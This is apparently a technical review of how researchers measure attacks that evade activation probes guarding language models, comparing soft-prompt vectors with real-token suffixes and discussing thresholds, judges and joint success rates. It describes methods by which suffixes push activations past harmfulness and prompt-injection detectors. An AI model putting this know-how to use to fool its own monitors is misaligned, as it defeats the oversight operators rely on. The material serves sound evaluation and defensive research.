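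In large models the two explanations are hard to separate. A real vocabulary allows far too many strings to search exhaustively, so a poor result with tokens may mean that no good string exists or that the search missed it. Searches over vectors can also fail. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) studies models that reason in continuous vectors instead of words. In theory such vectors are much more expressive, but earlier attempts to train with them ran into serious difficulties. The best results in the paper's comparisons came from training a model with continuous vectors and then running it with ordinary tokens.

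### How soft prompts arose

Soft prompts began as a way to save storage. Around 2020, developers usually adapted a language model to a task by retraining all its weights, which produced a full copy of the model for each task. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, made this look impractical. It could also do many tasks from a written instruction and a few examples, but not as well as a retrained model. Lester and colleagues quote a score of 71.8 for GPT-3 used this way on SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language-understanding tasks. T5, with 11 billion parameters, scored 89.3 after retraining.

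Several groups tried learned vectors as a compromise in 2021. In January, Li and Liang's *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) froze the model and learned a short prefix for each task. In March, *GPT Understands, Too* (2021) placed learned vectors among the words of a prompt, arguing that searching over real words is hard and gives worse results because neural networks are continuous. In April, Lester and colleagues simplified the method to a few learned vectors in front of the embedded input. With the largest T5, this matched full retraining on SuperGLUE, and even a single vector gave strong results, but smaller models did noticeably worse than with full retraining. In July, the survey *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021) described the approach as removing the constraint that a prompt's vectors be the embeddings of real words.

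Li and Liang had already compared the reach of different inputs. Their full prefix consists of learned activations at every layer, so the model's own layers don't compute them from an input. They also tested a weaker version with learned vectors only at the embedding layer, much like a soft prompt. Both had to make a medium-sized GPT-2 turn tables of restaurant data into sentences, scored by BLEU, which measures overlap with sentences that people wrote:

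| What the search may change | Learned positions | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings only | 1 | 48.1 |
| Embeddings only | 10 | 62.2 |
| Embeddings only | 20 | 61.9 |
| Activations at every layer | Full prefix | 69.7 |

From this, Li and Liang derived a chain of increasing expressive power: discrete prompts, then learned embeddings, then full prefixes. They measured only the last two. The position of discrete prompts rests on the subset argument that, on the loss that training minimises, the best learned embeddings must do at least as well as the best real tokens. The figure of 62.2 isn't strictly a ceiling for text, because it comes from one search and uses a different measure on new tables.

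The same study also found that training was sensitive to the starting point. When examples were scarce, a full prefix that started from the activations of real words did much better than one that started at random. Beyond a certain length, the extra freedom of a longer prefix lowered the training loss but slightly worsened results on new examples.

### Steering a model to answer in German

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026), a student thesis from ETH Zürich, compares real tokens with free vectors on modern chat models. Akar wanted the models to answer English prompts in German without instructing them to in the prompt or changing their activations while they answered. The comparison uses 30 harmless prompts.

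Akar built a steering vector from the average difference between activations on German and English text. Adding this vector to the model's activations at the formatting tokens between the user's text and the answer gave the target activations. For each prompt, Akar then searched for a 20-token suffix that brought the activations at those positions as close to the target as possible. A second version kept the same target but replaced the tokens with 20 free vectors, which Akar calls a soft suffix.

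An automatic language detector judged the answers. At the stronger setting, the steering vector was twice as large as at the weaker one.

| Model | Suffix | German answers, weaker setting | German answers, stronger setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | Real tokens | 53.3% (16 of 30) | 86.7% (26 of 30) |
| Gemma 2, 2B | Free vectors | 96.7% (29 of 30) | 93.3% (28 of 30) |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | Real tokens | 80.0% (24 of 30) | 96.7% (29 of 30) |
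| Qwen3, 1.7B | Free vectors | 93.3% (28 of 30) | 70.0% (21 of 30) |

At the weaker setting, free vectors did better on both models. At the stronger setting, they were ahead by two prompts on Gemma, which is too few to mean much, and did clearly worse on Qwen.

The loss on Qwen is consistent with the subset argument. The search minimised the distance to the target activations, and Akar reports that free vectors got closer than any token suffix. But getting closer did not always produce more German. At the stronger setting, Qwen often returned nothing. Akar attributes this to the steering vector being too strong, which pushed the activations to extreme values that the model could not turn into text. Real tokens couldn't get as close to that target, which probably kept the model working normally.

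A test of a probe can go wrong in the same way. If the search mainly rewards a low probe score, free vectors may reach a very low score by leaving the model unable to answer. A text attack with a higher probe score could then succeed more often at both evading the probe and getting an answer.

Some of the gap at the weaker setting may come from the search over tokens rather than the tokens themselves. When Akar repeated the Gemma test with more precise arithmetic, real tokens reached 70.0% instead of 53.3%, though this difference is within the variation between runs. Changing the search objective made a larger difference. At the stronger setting on Gemma, a search that aimed for the target activations reached 86.7%, while one that aimed for a fixed German opening sentence reached only 36.7%. Both searches could choose from the same strings, so the second search failed to find strings that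 worked much better.

Akar also replaced the learned vectors with their nearest tokens, and the resulting suffixes produced no German answers. Some text suffixes did work, but they were not the ones nearest to the vectors that worked.

### What a fluency constraint costs

Requiring the text to be readable shrinks the set again. If a reader would accept about 20 different tokens at each position, an invented but not unreasonable number, there are 20²⁰ (about 10²⁶) readable strings of 20 tokens, compared with 10¹⁰⁸ without the constraint.

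In practice, searches often add a penalty for unlikely text instead of forbidding it, so they minimise *f*(*x*) + λ*P*(*x*). Here *P* is the penalty and λ sets how much it counts. Raising λ can never lower the value of *f* at the optimum. To see this, let *x*₁ be the best text for λ₁ and *x*₂ the best for a larger λ₂. Each is at least as good as the other under its own weight:

*f*(*x*₁) + λ₁*P*(*x*₁) ≤ *f*(*x*₂) + λ₁*P*(*x*₂)

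*f*(*x*₂) + λ₂*P*(*x*₂) ≤ *f*(*x*₁) + λ₂*P*(*x*₁)

Adding the two lines and cancelling gives *P*(*x*₂) ≤ *P*(*x*₁), so *x*₂ is at least as fluent as *x*₁. Combining this with the first line gives *f*(*x*₁) ≤ *f*(*x*₂).

Akar's experiments with shared suffixes seem at first to show the opposite. One suffix, fitted to 20 prompts at once, made Gemma answer in German on 22 of 30 new prompts (73.3%). In another run, Akar stopped the search halfway, had GPT-5.5 rewrite the garbled suffix as coherent text of the same length, and continued the search from there. The final suffix worked on 29 of the 30 new prompts (96.7%).

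This doesn't measure the effect of a fluency constraint, because the search went on swapping tokens after the rewrite without regard for readability, so the final suffix may not have been readable either. When Akar asked for the rewrite only at the end, which does leave readable text, the success rate on Gemma was 70.0% with GPT-5.5 as the rewriter and zero with a smaller Llama model. On Llama 3.2, the late rewrite by GPT-5.5 still worked 93.3% of the time.

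The rewrite midway through the search more likely helped by giving the search a better place to continue from. It sharply raised the loss at first, but the final loss was about the same as without it. The resulting suffix did work better on other models and on prompts outside the search. When Akar moved the ordinary shared suffix from the small Gemma model to the nine-billion-parameter version, it produced German on only 5% of prompts. The suffix made with the rewrite did so on 100%, although on a different and harder set of prompts. A string fitted to the quirks of one model may fail on another, but a suffix that contains something like an instruction can work on any model that understands the instruction.

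Whether this carries over to probes is doubtful. A goal like "Answer in German" can be stated in plain words, and chat models learn to follow such requests. Another language model can guess the intention behind a garbled suffix and write it out. Keeping a probe's score low has no comparable wording, because the probe computes its score from the activations and doesn't follow instructions. A request to look harmless need not move the activations in the direction that lowers the score, and the rewriting model can't infer that direction from a garbled suffix.

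Readable text may still have an effect in another way. If a probe responds partly to how dangerous a request sounds, as Tsatsos's seemed to, calmer phrasing might lower the score. That would depend on a flaw in the particular probe, which better training examples might remove. The German experiment can't settle the matter, because ordinary text already easily produces the behaviour it targeted.

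## How to count a successful evasion

Studies that test probes often report the rate of harmful answers and the rate of probe alarms separately. Neither figure gives the joint success rate, which is the share of attempts that produced a harmful answer without raising an alarm. *SoK* counts an attack on any guardrail as successful only if it meets both conditions, and it separates the success rate from the rate at which attempts get past the guardrail. These two rates can differ a good deal. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which covers agents that act in a physical or simulated environment, notes that harm is typically rarer than a missed detection, because an agent may fail to carry out an instruction that got past the guardrail.

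### Why two separate rates leave a range

Suppose that in 100 attempts the model gives 60 harmful answers and the probe stays silent 50 times. At most 50 attempts can have succeeded, since the probe was silent in only 50. At least 10 must have succeeded, because only 40 attempts had a harmless answer and these can account for at most 40 of the silent ones. Joint success therefore lies anywhere from 10% to 50%:

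| Outcome | Lowest joint success | Unrelated outcomes | Highest joint success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer, probe silent | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Harmful answer, alarm | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Harmless answer, probe silent | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Harmless answer, alarm | 0 | 20 | 40 |

The two separate rates are the same in all three columns, but the columns describe very different probes. In the column with the lowest joint success, the probe raises alarms only on harmful answers. In the column with the highest, it misses most harmful answers and raises an alarm on every harmless one.

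For a share *p* of harmful answers and a share *q* of silent attempts, the bounds are

max(0, *p* + *q* − 1) ≤ joint success ≤ min(*p*, *q*)

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give an exact formula for two safeguards that receive the same input, and it works equally well here:

joint success = *pq* + ρ√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

The correlation ρ is positive if harmful answers are more common when the probe does not fire. In the example, joint success is 0.30 + 0.245ρ, and ρ can range only from about −0.82 to 0.82. Multiplying the two rates gives 30%, which is correct only if ρ is zero.

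Alotaibi and Ahmed's results on plain harmful requests, with no attack, suggest that the independence assumption can fail. The undefended model answered 7% of the requests harmfully, and a probe on a middle layer blocked 89% of the requests. Multiplying 7% by the 11% that the probe missed gives an expected joint success rate of 0.8%. The measured rate was 3%. That is only a few requests out of 100, but the gap is plausible, because a request that sounds mild enough for the model to answer may also get a low score from the probe.

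Papers also differ in which prompts they use to compute recall. If recall covers only the attempts that produced harmful answers, joint success is exactly *p*(1 − recall), which is 30% when *p* is 60% and recall is 50%. If it covers all attack attempts, 1 − recall is the share of attempts the probe misses, and only the bounds on joint success apply. If it comes from a separate set of prompts, such as unmodified harmful requests, even the bounds don't apply, because the attack may have changed the probe's scores.

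When recall on the attacked attempts is zero, the two figures determine the joint success rate exactly. The probe never flags an attempt, so *q* = 1. If 60% of answers are harmful, the lower bound is 0.6 + 1 − 1 = 0.6 and the upper bound is also 0.6, so joint success is 60%. Alotaibi and Ahmed describe such a probe, which blocked none of 100 optimised prompts.

Combining results from separate searches is even riskier, because an input that elicits a harmful answer may not be the one that evades the probe. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked six safeguards one at a time and found that, on 47% of requests, all six had failed. When they attacked the six together as one system, 57% of attempts succeeded. Testing how well a model and its probe hold up in combination therefore requires attacking both at once.

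### Why a busy service needs recall at a low false-alarm rate

A common measure of a probe's performance is its AUROC, the probability that a random harmful example scores higher than a random benign one. AUROC averages performance over all possible thresholds, including many no operator would use.

Suppose two probes each score 200 benign requests and ten harmful ones. Probe A ranks every harmful request above 190 of the benign requests but below the other ten benign ones. Probe B ranks nine harmful requests above all the benign ones and the tenth above half of them. Both probes have an AUROC of 0.95. If at most 1% of benign requests (two of the 200) may trigger an alarm, probe A catches none of the harmful requests and probe B catches nine.

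Harmful requests are rare on a busy service. Suppose 100 in a million are harmful and a probe flags 90 of them. At a 1% false-positive rate, it would also flag about 10,000 harmless requests, far more than the harmful ones. At 10% it would flag about 100,000, so high recall at that threshold is of little use.

He and colleagues achieved their large gain in recall at 1% false positives over a probe whose AUROC was already 97.4%. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found a more extreme mismatch between AUROC and recall in monitors that predict whether an agent will obey an instruction hidden in a tool's output. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.92, but at the threshold meant for 5% false alarms it detected none of the 38 cases containing an unsafe attempt.

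AUROC and recall at a set false-alarm rate can even move in opposite directions. In an exploratory test, Gao trained a refusal-predicting probe specifically to do well at false-alarm rates up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but recall at the threshold set for a 10% rate rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. In a version aimed at 5%, recall fell from 72% to 57%, so the method isn't a reliable improvement.

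An AUROC also cannot be turned into a bound on joint success. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021), which studied detectors for image classifiers, could derive a useful bound on the combined error from a false-positive rate and a false-negative rate at one fixed threshold, but not from a single AUROC.

### How a threshold can create or hide an evasion

Suppose five harmful requests score 5.0, 4.2, 3.6, 3.1 and 2.4 on their own. With an attack's added text they score 2.6, 2.2, 1.9, 1.4 and 0.8, and the model answers all five harmfully. These scores are invented, as are the thresholds:

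| Threshold | Benign requests that exceed it | Caught without added text | Caught with added text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | Almost none | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 3.0 | 1% of ordinary requests | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 1.2 | 1% of benign requests with similar added text | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 0.5 | 25% of ordinary requests | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

At a threshold of 5.5, joint success is 100%, but the probe would have missed the plain requests too, so the attack did not cause the misses. Joint success falls to zero at a threshold of 0.5, even though the attack lowered every score by about half or more. The operator could hardly use that threshold anyway, because a quarter of ordinary users would trigger alarms.

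The attack evades a probe deployed with a threshold of 3.0. At a threshold of 1.2, however, the probe can still distinguish most of the attacked requests from benign text of the same form. To use the lower threshold, the operator would have to recognise that form and apply 1.2 only to it, because applying 1.2 to all traffic would produce too many false alarms. For an unreadable suffix, there may be no natural benign traffic to calibrate a separate threshold on.

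Thresholds can also miss their intended false-alarm rate without any attack. Gao's thresholds, set for a 10% false-alarm rate, produced rates of 18.7% to 20.0% on the agent test. Alotaibi and Ahmed set their middle-layer probe to block 1% of 805 general instructions. On 100 benign prompts written as counterparts to harmful ones, the model and probe together refused 26%, compared with 8% for the model alone. Such prompts are harder than ordinary traffic, so the result doesn't measure a typical service's false-alarm rate, but it shows how much the rate depends on the choice of benign examples.

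Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold that minimises a weighted average of errors, rather than fixing a false-alarm rate in advance. False alarms on ordinary traffic count ten times as much as missed attacks. They use separate prompts and deliberately different kinds of data for training, setting the threshold and testing, so a threshold is less likely to score well only because it was tuned on data similar to the test data.

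A small benign sample also makes the false-alarm rate uncertain. If an operator uses the highest of *m* independent benign scores as the threshold, the chance that more than a share α of future benign requests will exceed it is at most (1 − α)^*m*. Gao calculates that an operator needs at least 59 benign examples to keep that chance to 5% for a false-alarm rate of 5%. By the same formula, a rate of 1% requires 299. One of Gao's tests had only 23 benign examples, so the procedure set no threshold. With 1,000 benign requests, using the eleventh-highest score as the threshold gives a false-alarm rate of 1% on that sample, but the operator must use the fifth-highest to have 95% confidence that the rate on future requests will be no more than 1%.

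It also matters whether the false-positive rate applies to messages or whole conversations. If each message in a harmless ten-message conversation has an independent 5% chance of triggering an alarm, about 40% of such conversations will trigger at least one.

### What small samples permit

A test with no successful evasions may sound conclusive even if it was too small to find one. If the true joint success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no success in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the one-sided 95% upper limit:

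upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Attempts without a success | Upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

Zero successes in 20 attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. If the true rate were 10%, 12% of such tests would find no successes. Rates in the middle are also uncertain. For ten successes in 20 attempts, the usual two-sided 95% interval runs from about 27% to 73%.

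Recall on harmful answers is measured on an even smaller sample. Suppose only six of the 20 attempts produced a harmful answer and the probe caught all six. Joint success still has an upper limit of 14%, but the probe's miss rate on harmful answers could be as high as 39%. Much of the protection in that test came from the model's refusals, which a better jailbreak might remove.

These limits assume independent attempts. Five requests tried four times each give less information than 20 different requests tried once each, because some requests are much easier to get answered than others. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's main experiment, the request accounted for an estimated 69% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded.

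### Repeated tries

Many studies count a request as a success if any of several tries works. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, calculate that a method with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 independent tries. Counting this way raises the reported success rate about 60-fold without any improvement in the method.

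Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, discuss a published comparison between a method that succeeded on 89% of requests with 392 tries per request and one that succeeded on 31% with a single try. They also sent 160 unmodified requests from another study to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, and 83% of the requests received at least one answer judged harmful. That study had reported 31% with one try each, though with a different judge. Some of the requests were barely harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. An attack with a large search budget should therefore have to beat repeating the unmodified request the same number of times.

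Evasions are easier to miscount when a study tries each request several times, because a successful evasion requires a harmful answer and no alarm in the same try. For example, one try might produce a harmful answer with an alarm, and another a refusal with no alarm. If the study checks separately whether any try was harmful and whether any try raised no alarm, it will count an evasion although none took place.

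Each additional try also gives the probe another chance to raise an alarm. With a joint success rate of 5% per try, an attacker who makes 50 independent tries has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. But if half of all tries trigger an alarm, those 50 tries will almost certainly trigger many. These alarms matter if the operator reviews them or suspends accounts, so a study should report how many came before the first success.

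### How the judge changes the result

The simplest judge searches an answer for phrases such as "I cannot" and counts the attempt as successful if it finds none. It therefore counts an empty answer or a string of unrelated words as a success.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, compared automatic judges with human ratings of 1,361 answers on a scale from 0 to 1. Phrase matching overstated the human score by 0.48 on average. Their own grader, a language model with written instructions, overstated it by 0.01. It checks whether the model refused and rates how specific and convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5 and then rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

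score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal scores zero. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.5)/2 = 0.625, which counts as a success if the cut-off is 0.5. An answer with the lowest rating on both scales also scores zero, even though the model didn't refuse.

Nguyen and colleagues applied both approaches to attacks that translate requests into languages with little training data. Phrase matching gave a success rate of 96.0%, while a different language model following Souly and colleagues' instructions gave 2.7%. On one of the three models, 31 of 50 selected answers only translated the request back into English. In a separate test, they sent 50 unchanged requests to a model 100 times each. Every request got at least one answer without a refusal phrase, but the language model grader found a harmful answer for only half the requests.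 These experiments used three small open models, so the size of the gap may differ for other models.

This weakness is especially serious for free vectors, which can leave a model unable to write sensible text. Suppose a phrase-matching judge counts 60 of 100 answers as harmful, but 20 of these are gibberish. The probe correctly leaves all 20 unflagged, but it also misses 10 of the 40 answers that really are harmful. The reported joint success rate would then be 30%, when the true rate is 10%.

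Stricter graders make mistakes too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four model judges with 6,642 human labels and found that the judges often did little better than chance on answers produced by attacks. People labelled only answers that another automatic judge had already marked as harmful, which left out many easy refusals, so the judges' accuracy over all answers is probably higher. The labellers counted a willing attempt as harmful even if the instructions wouldn't work, whereas Souly and colleagues wanted to know whether an answer was useful.

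*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends multiplying a success rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of answers it marks harmful that people also consider harmful. For joint success, precision must be calculated only from the attempts that the probe did not flag. In the gibberish example, overall precision is 40 out of 60, which would lower the measured joint success rate from 30% to only 20%. Precision among the unflagged attempts is 10 out of 30, which gives the true rate of 10%.

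Judges can also understate success. Alotaibi and Ahmed's judge declined to rate 240 of 8,003 answers, and another judge rated 167 of those harmful. Counting unrated answers as failed attacks would have lowered the success rates of most of their optimised attacks by seven to nine percentage points.

Even a judge with the same overall accuracy everywhere can distort a comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula

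expected reported rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

where TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly marks as harmful. In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right on 80% of each system's answers. The reported rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%. This happens if, for one system, the judge recognises 76% of harmful answers and wrongly marks 16% of harmless ones, while for the other the figures are 90% and 30%. Free vectors and readable text may lead to very different kinds of answers, so anyone comparing them should check the judge separately on each.

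### Questions to ask about a reported rate

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns that the items on its checklist are neither necessary nor sufficient for a good evaluation. The same is true of the following questions, but they catch most of the problems described above.

- Did the study count harmful answers and silent probes in the same attempts? If it reports only separate rates from those attempts, what range do they allow?
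- At what false-alarm rate did the authors set the threshold, and on which benign requests? How many unmodified harmful requests does the probe catch at that threshold?
- Does the judge look for refusal phrases or ask whether the answer helps? Did people check its decisions for each kind of attack, and did the attack use the same judge to guide its search?
- How many different requests did the test include, and how many harmful answers does the recall figure rest on?
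- Did the authors test a shared suffix or soft prompt on requests that played no part in the search? Had the probe seen the test requests in training? In one public dataset that Gao used, 207 of 969 test requests also appeared in the training data, although removing them changed recall only slightly.
- How many tries did each request get, how many alarms did they trigger, and how well does an unmodified request do with the same number?

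## What the measured success rates show

Harmfulness probes catch most jailbreaks that aim only to get an answer out of the model. Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024), in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, trained probes on the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 with plain harmful and benign exchanges. They then tested the probes on seven kinds of jailbreak, using only attempts that had produced a harmful answer. At a 1% false-positive rate, linear probes caught 84% on average when they used the prompt and 95% when they used the answer. For jailbreaks in which another language model rewrites the request, the figures were 64% and 95%. A simpler probe, whose weights are the difference between the average harmful and the average benign activation, caught 40% across all seven kinds when it used the prompt and 72% when it used the answer.

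### Free vectors aimed at the probe

The probes did far worse when the attack also targeted them. With free vectors, Bailey and colleagues often cut recall from 100% to 0% while about 90% of answers were still harmful. If both figures cover the same attempts, the attack both evaded the probe and got a harmful answer about 90% of the time. The vectors formed a single suffix that was tested on requests not used in the search, so it was a soft prompt, and the result doesn't depend on fitting vectors to each request.

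Evasion also carried over between probes. Vectors aimed at a linear probe also evaded small neural-network probes. Vectors aimed at answer-reading probes evaded prompt-reading ones, but not the other way round. This suggests that keeping a probe's weights secret may not help much if an attacker can train a substitute on the same model. However, the probes in this test were all trained on the same data, whereas an outsider would have to train a substitute on different data.

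The conference version (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2026) gives the same main figures and adds that some probe designs are more robust than others. It also describes an "obfuscation tax". The model made more errors when writing SQL, a language for querying databases, if it was also evading the monitors. Souly and colleagues' grader, which judged the harmful answers, doesn't test whether instructions work, so some of the answers counted in the 90% may be less useful to an attacker than they would have been without the evasion.

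### Whether the drop with real tokens measures the cost of text

With suffixes made of real tokens, Bailey and colleagues got only partial evasion and fewer harmful answers. Answer-reading probes in particular still caught some of the attacks. It is tempting to treat the difference from free vectors as the price of being limited to text, but the two tests differed in several other ways:

| | Free vectors | Real tokens | Likely effect on the gap |
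|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Weights of the model and the probe | Output probabilities and probe scores | Widens it |
| Requests each suffix had to serve | Many, including new ones | One, known in advance | Narrows it |
| Length of the suffix | Fixed | Free to vary | Narrows it |
| Requests in the test | A full test set | 20 | Could go either way |

The second row matters because the researchers also looked for real-token suffixes that would work on many requests and found none that evaded the probes. The gap would have been wider than the one they reported if they had compared shared vector suffixes with shared real-token suffixes. But it might have been narrower if the text search had been given the same access as the vector search, and these results don't show which effect is larger.

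A success rate measured on only 20 requests is also imprecise. If 15 of the 20 answers were harmful, for example, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from 51% to 91%, which includes the rate reported for free vectors.

A cleaner comparison would test free vectors and text on the same requests, with the same access and suffix length, and fit each input to a single request. It would then count the requests on which only one kind succeeded. Even that would need more than 20 requests. Suppose only one kind succeeded on five of the requests, and it was free vectors each time. If the two were equally effective, a five-to-zero split in either direction would still occur about 6% of the time.

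The result for text suffixes also depended on the search method. One widely used method found no real-token suffixes that evaded the probes, while another found some after long runs. If the researchers had tried only the first, they might have reported that the probes withstand text suffixes. They didn't require the suffixes to be readable, so the result doesn't show how much a fluency constraint would reduce the attack's success.

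### Probes for injected instructions

Real tokens were far more successful in a different test. Jahed and Alouani (2026), in *Bypassing Prompt Injection Detectors through Evasive Injections*, studied models that answer a user's question using outside documents, which may contain a hidden instruction called a prompt injection. The probes detect *task drift*, the shift in a model's activations when it switches from the user's task to the hidden one. With one real-token suffix per model, 93.9% of test cases evaded all five probes on the small Phi-3 model and 99.6% did on Llama 3. Without a suffix, 0.17% of the Llama 3 cases did.

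The test covered more than 31,000 cases, and the thresholds didn't favour the attacker. Excluding the unreliable first-layer probe, each Llama probe raised a false alarm on 5% to 9% of clean cases, and the Phi-3 probes did so on 3% to 22%. Probes with such high false-alarm rates should be harder to evade than probes set to a 1% rate. The result therefore shows that real tokens can move activations across the boundaries of several linear probes at once, even when the same suffix is used on thousands of inputs.

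The success rate of text suffixes against a task-drift probe doesn't show that text can evade a harmfulness probe at the same rate. A hidden instruction counts as task drift even if it is harmless, such as a question about the White House, so a suffix can evade the probe by hiding that the model has a second task, without having to hide anything harmful. The model may also follow the hidden instruction without any help from the suffix, whereas a jailbreak suffix usually has to overcome the model's refusal as well as keep the harmfulness score low.

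Jahed and Alouani also counted only evasion. For Llama, 99.63% of cases evaded all the probes, so the share that both evaded them and obeyed the hidden instruction must be within 0.4 percentage points of the share that obeyed it. They didn't measure how often the model obeyed, so the joint success rate could be almost anything. In a selection of answers they looked at, Llama behaved much as it did without the suffix and followed some of the hidden instructions, while Phi-3 mostly ignored the user and wrote about words in the suffix. They argue that this disruption can still serve an attacker, which is plausible for prompt injection, but it doesn't help somebody who wants instructions for making a weapon.

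### Two more text results on harmfulness probes

*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* also tests its probe, which scores the first few answer tokens, against text chosen to score low on it. On a Llama model, the probe caught 65% of these attacks, but 30% of all attempts still produced a harmful answer, so nearly all the attacks it missed succeeded. On a Mistral model, a probe built to detect prefilling caught none of the variants, but this is better evidence about using a specialised probe outside its purpose than about real tokens in general.

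Results can also depend heavily on the probe's threshold. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), an attacker with full access used real tokens to attack a probe that averages its scores, and reduced its recall from 100% to zero. The attack's success rate rose from 6.7% to 95.0%, the same as with no defence. The probe's threshold was a probability of 0.5, which corresponds to a score of zero. The attack pushed the score down to −7.7, but benign requests scored even lower. With a threshold set at 1% false positives, the same probe caught all the attacked requests.

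An operator could have prevented this evasion without changing the probe's weights. However, the suffixes came from a search against the probe as deployed, so a new search might find more effective ones. The result is also hard to reconcile with the partial evasion that Bailey and colleagues found at a 1% false positive rate, although differences in the models, probes or searches could explain the discrepancy.

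### What happens after retraining

Defenders can retrain a probe on successful attacks. Bailey and colleagues did this for more than 70 rounds with embedding attacks. After each round, the probe caught every earlier suffix, but a new one evaded it. Against a probe made of many linear directions, the share of harmful answers became erratic and settled at around 50%, but recall showed no lasting improvement.

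The researchers also tried changing the model to make its activations easier to classify with a fixed probe. Against the original model, an embedding attack took about ten minutes on one GPU to reach 95% harmful answers with zero probe recall. Against the changed model, it took about ten hours to reach 35% harmful answers, also with zero recall. The change made the attack much slower, but the researchers think that a differently balanced or longer attack would do better.

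Retraining looked more promising with text. After Jahed and Alouani trained the Phi-3 probes on a varied set of real-token suffixes, all five probes together flagged between 80% and 99% of cases with suffixes they had not seen. But retraining also raised false alarms on clean cases from 5.7% to 14.8% when an alarm required three of the five probes.

The evidence that probes can learn to resist text suffixes but not free vectors is weak. The unseen suffixes in the text test came from searches against the original probes, so they weren't adapted to the retrained ones. Jahed and Alouani also attacked the retrained probes directly and found it very difficult to obtain a working suffix, but they give no success rate, and the difficulty may be due to a poor search method rather than more robust probes.

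### Why a failed text search is weak evidence

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues tried to make Vicuna, an early open chat model, write toxic words. There were no strong automatic text attacks on chat models at the time. They tried two existing search methods, and the better one succeeded in at most 8% of cases. That could have meant that the model was robust or that the methods were bad at finding solutions.

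To tell these explanations apart, they built harmless puzzles with known answers. They put up to a million short strings in front of a passage of text and recorded which word GPT-2, a small older model, produced next. Then they picked a word that appeared only about once in a million tries, so at least one string was known to produce it. The search methods had to find that string or any other that produced the same word. The better method solved 11.1% of the puzzles and the other solved 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, the methods solved 30.6% and 9.5%.

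Even the better method missed most of the solutions known to exist, so its failure on Vicuna was weak evidence that no solution existed there. The same check would be useful for probes. Before treating a failed text search as evidence that a probe is robust, a tester could run the search against a deliberately weak probe that some text is known to evade.

Carlini and colleagues also attacked models that accept pictures. In these models, an image encoder turns the picture into vectors, which enter the language model alongside the token embeddings. Pixel values can change in very small steps, so the search was much easier and succeeded in every case on all four models. Users of a chat service that accepts pictures can therefore indirectly exert some influence over the vectors, but only within the range its image encoder can produce. The researchers conjectured that better searches would find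 text with similar effects.

A text attack published later in 2023 supported the conjecture. Schwinn and colleagues quote its success rates on harmful requests as 99% with Vicuna and 56% with Llama 2. The goals and scoring differ from those of the earlier test, so the rise from 8% isn't a precise measure of progress, but a model that had seemed to resist text attacks was clearly vulnerable to them.

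### The early lead of embedding attacks

In Schwinn and colleagues' 2024 experiments on open models, an attack that optimised free embedding vectors for one request obtained an affirmative reply about 10,000 times faster than comparable text attacks. A soft prompt they fitted to a quarter of the requests succeeded on 93.6% of the rest.

These figures measure attacks on refusal training, not on a probe, and the counting was generous. In one setting, success rose from 68.5% to 100% when the researchers counted a request as a success if any attempt during the search had worked. An answer often counted as a success if it contained no refusal phrase, and the researchers did not check whether answers were correct. They did find that answers under attack were at least as fluent as ordinary ones.

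Adding vectors to a soft prompt didn't always raise its success rate. On Vicuna, the success rate of the final soft prompt fell from 87.1% to 71.2% as the number of vectors grew.

Limiting how far the vectors may move can remove the advantage. In *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026), a tightly limited embedding attack failed to get any of 20 harmful prompts past a detector. The attack lowered the average score only from 3.681 to 3.675, far above the threshold of zero, so the result is not evidence that the detector would withstand unrestricted vectors.

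Beyer and colleagues found a correlation across models between the success rates of embedding attacks and text attacks, but testers can't use it to convert a quick embedding attack's success rate against a probe into one for text. The study included no probe. The researchers also counted a text attack as successful if any of 727 prompts for the same request worked, and many of those prompts might have triggered a probe.

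### Which results can be compared

| Study | Input type | Access | What had to succeed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bailey and colleagues | Soft prompt | Weights of model and probe | Harmful answer and evasion at 1% false positives | Recall from 100% to 0%, about 90% harmful answers |
| Bailey and colleagues | Real tokens, fitted to one request | Output probabilities and probe scores | The same | Partial evasion, fewer harmful answers |
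| *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* | Real tokens | Weights of model and probe | Harmful answer and evasion at a probability threshold of 0.5 | 95.0% success; no evasion once the threshold allowed 1% false positives |
| *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* | Real tokens | Probe scores | Harmful answer and evasion | 30% success on Llama |
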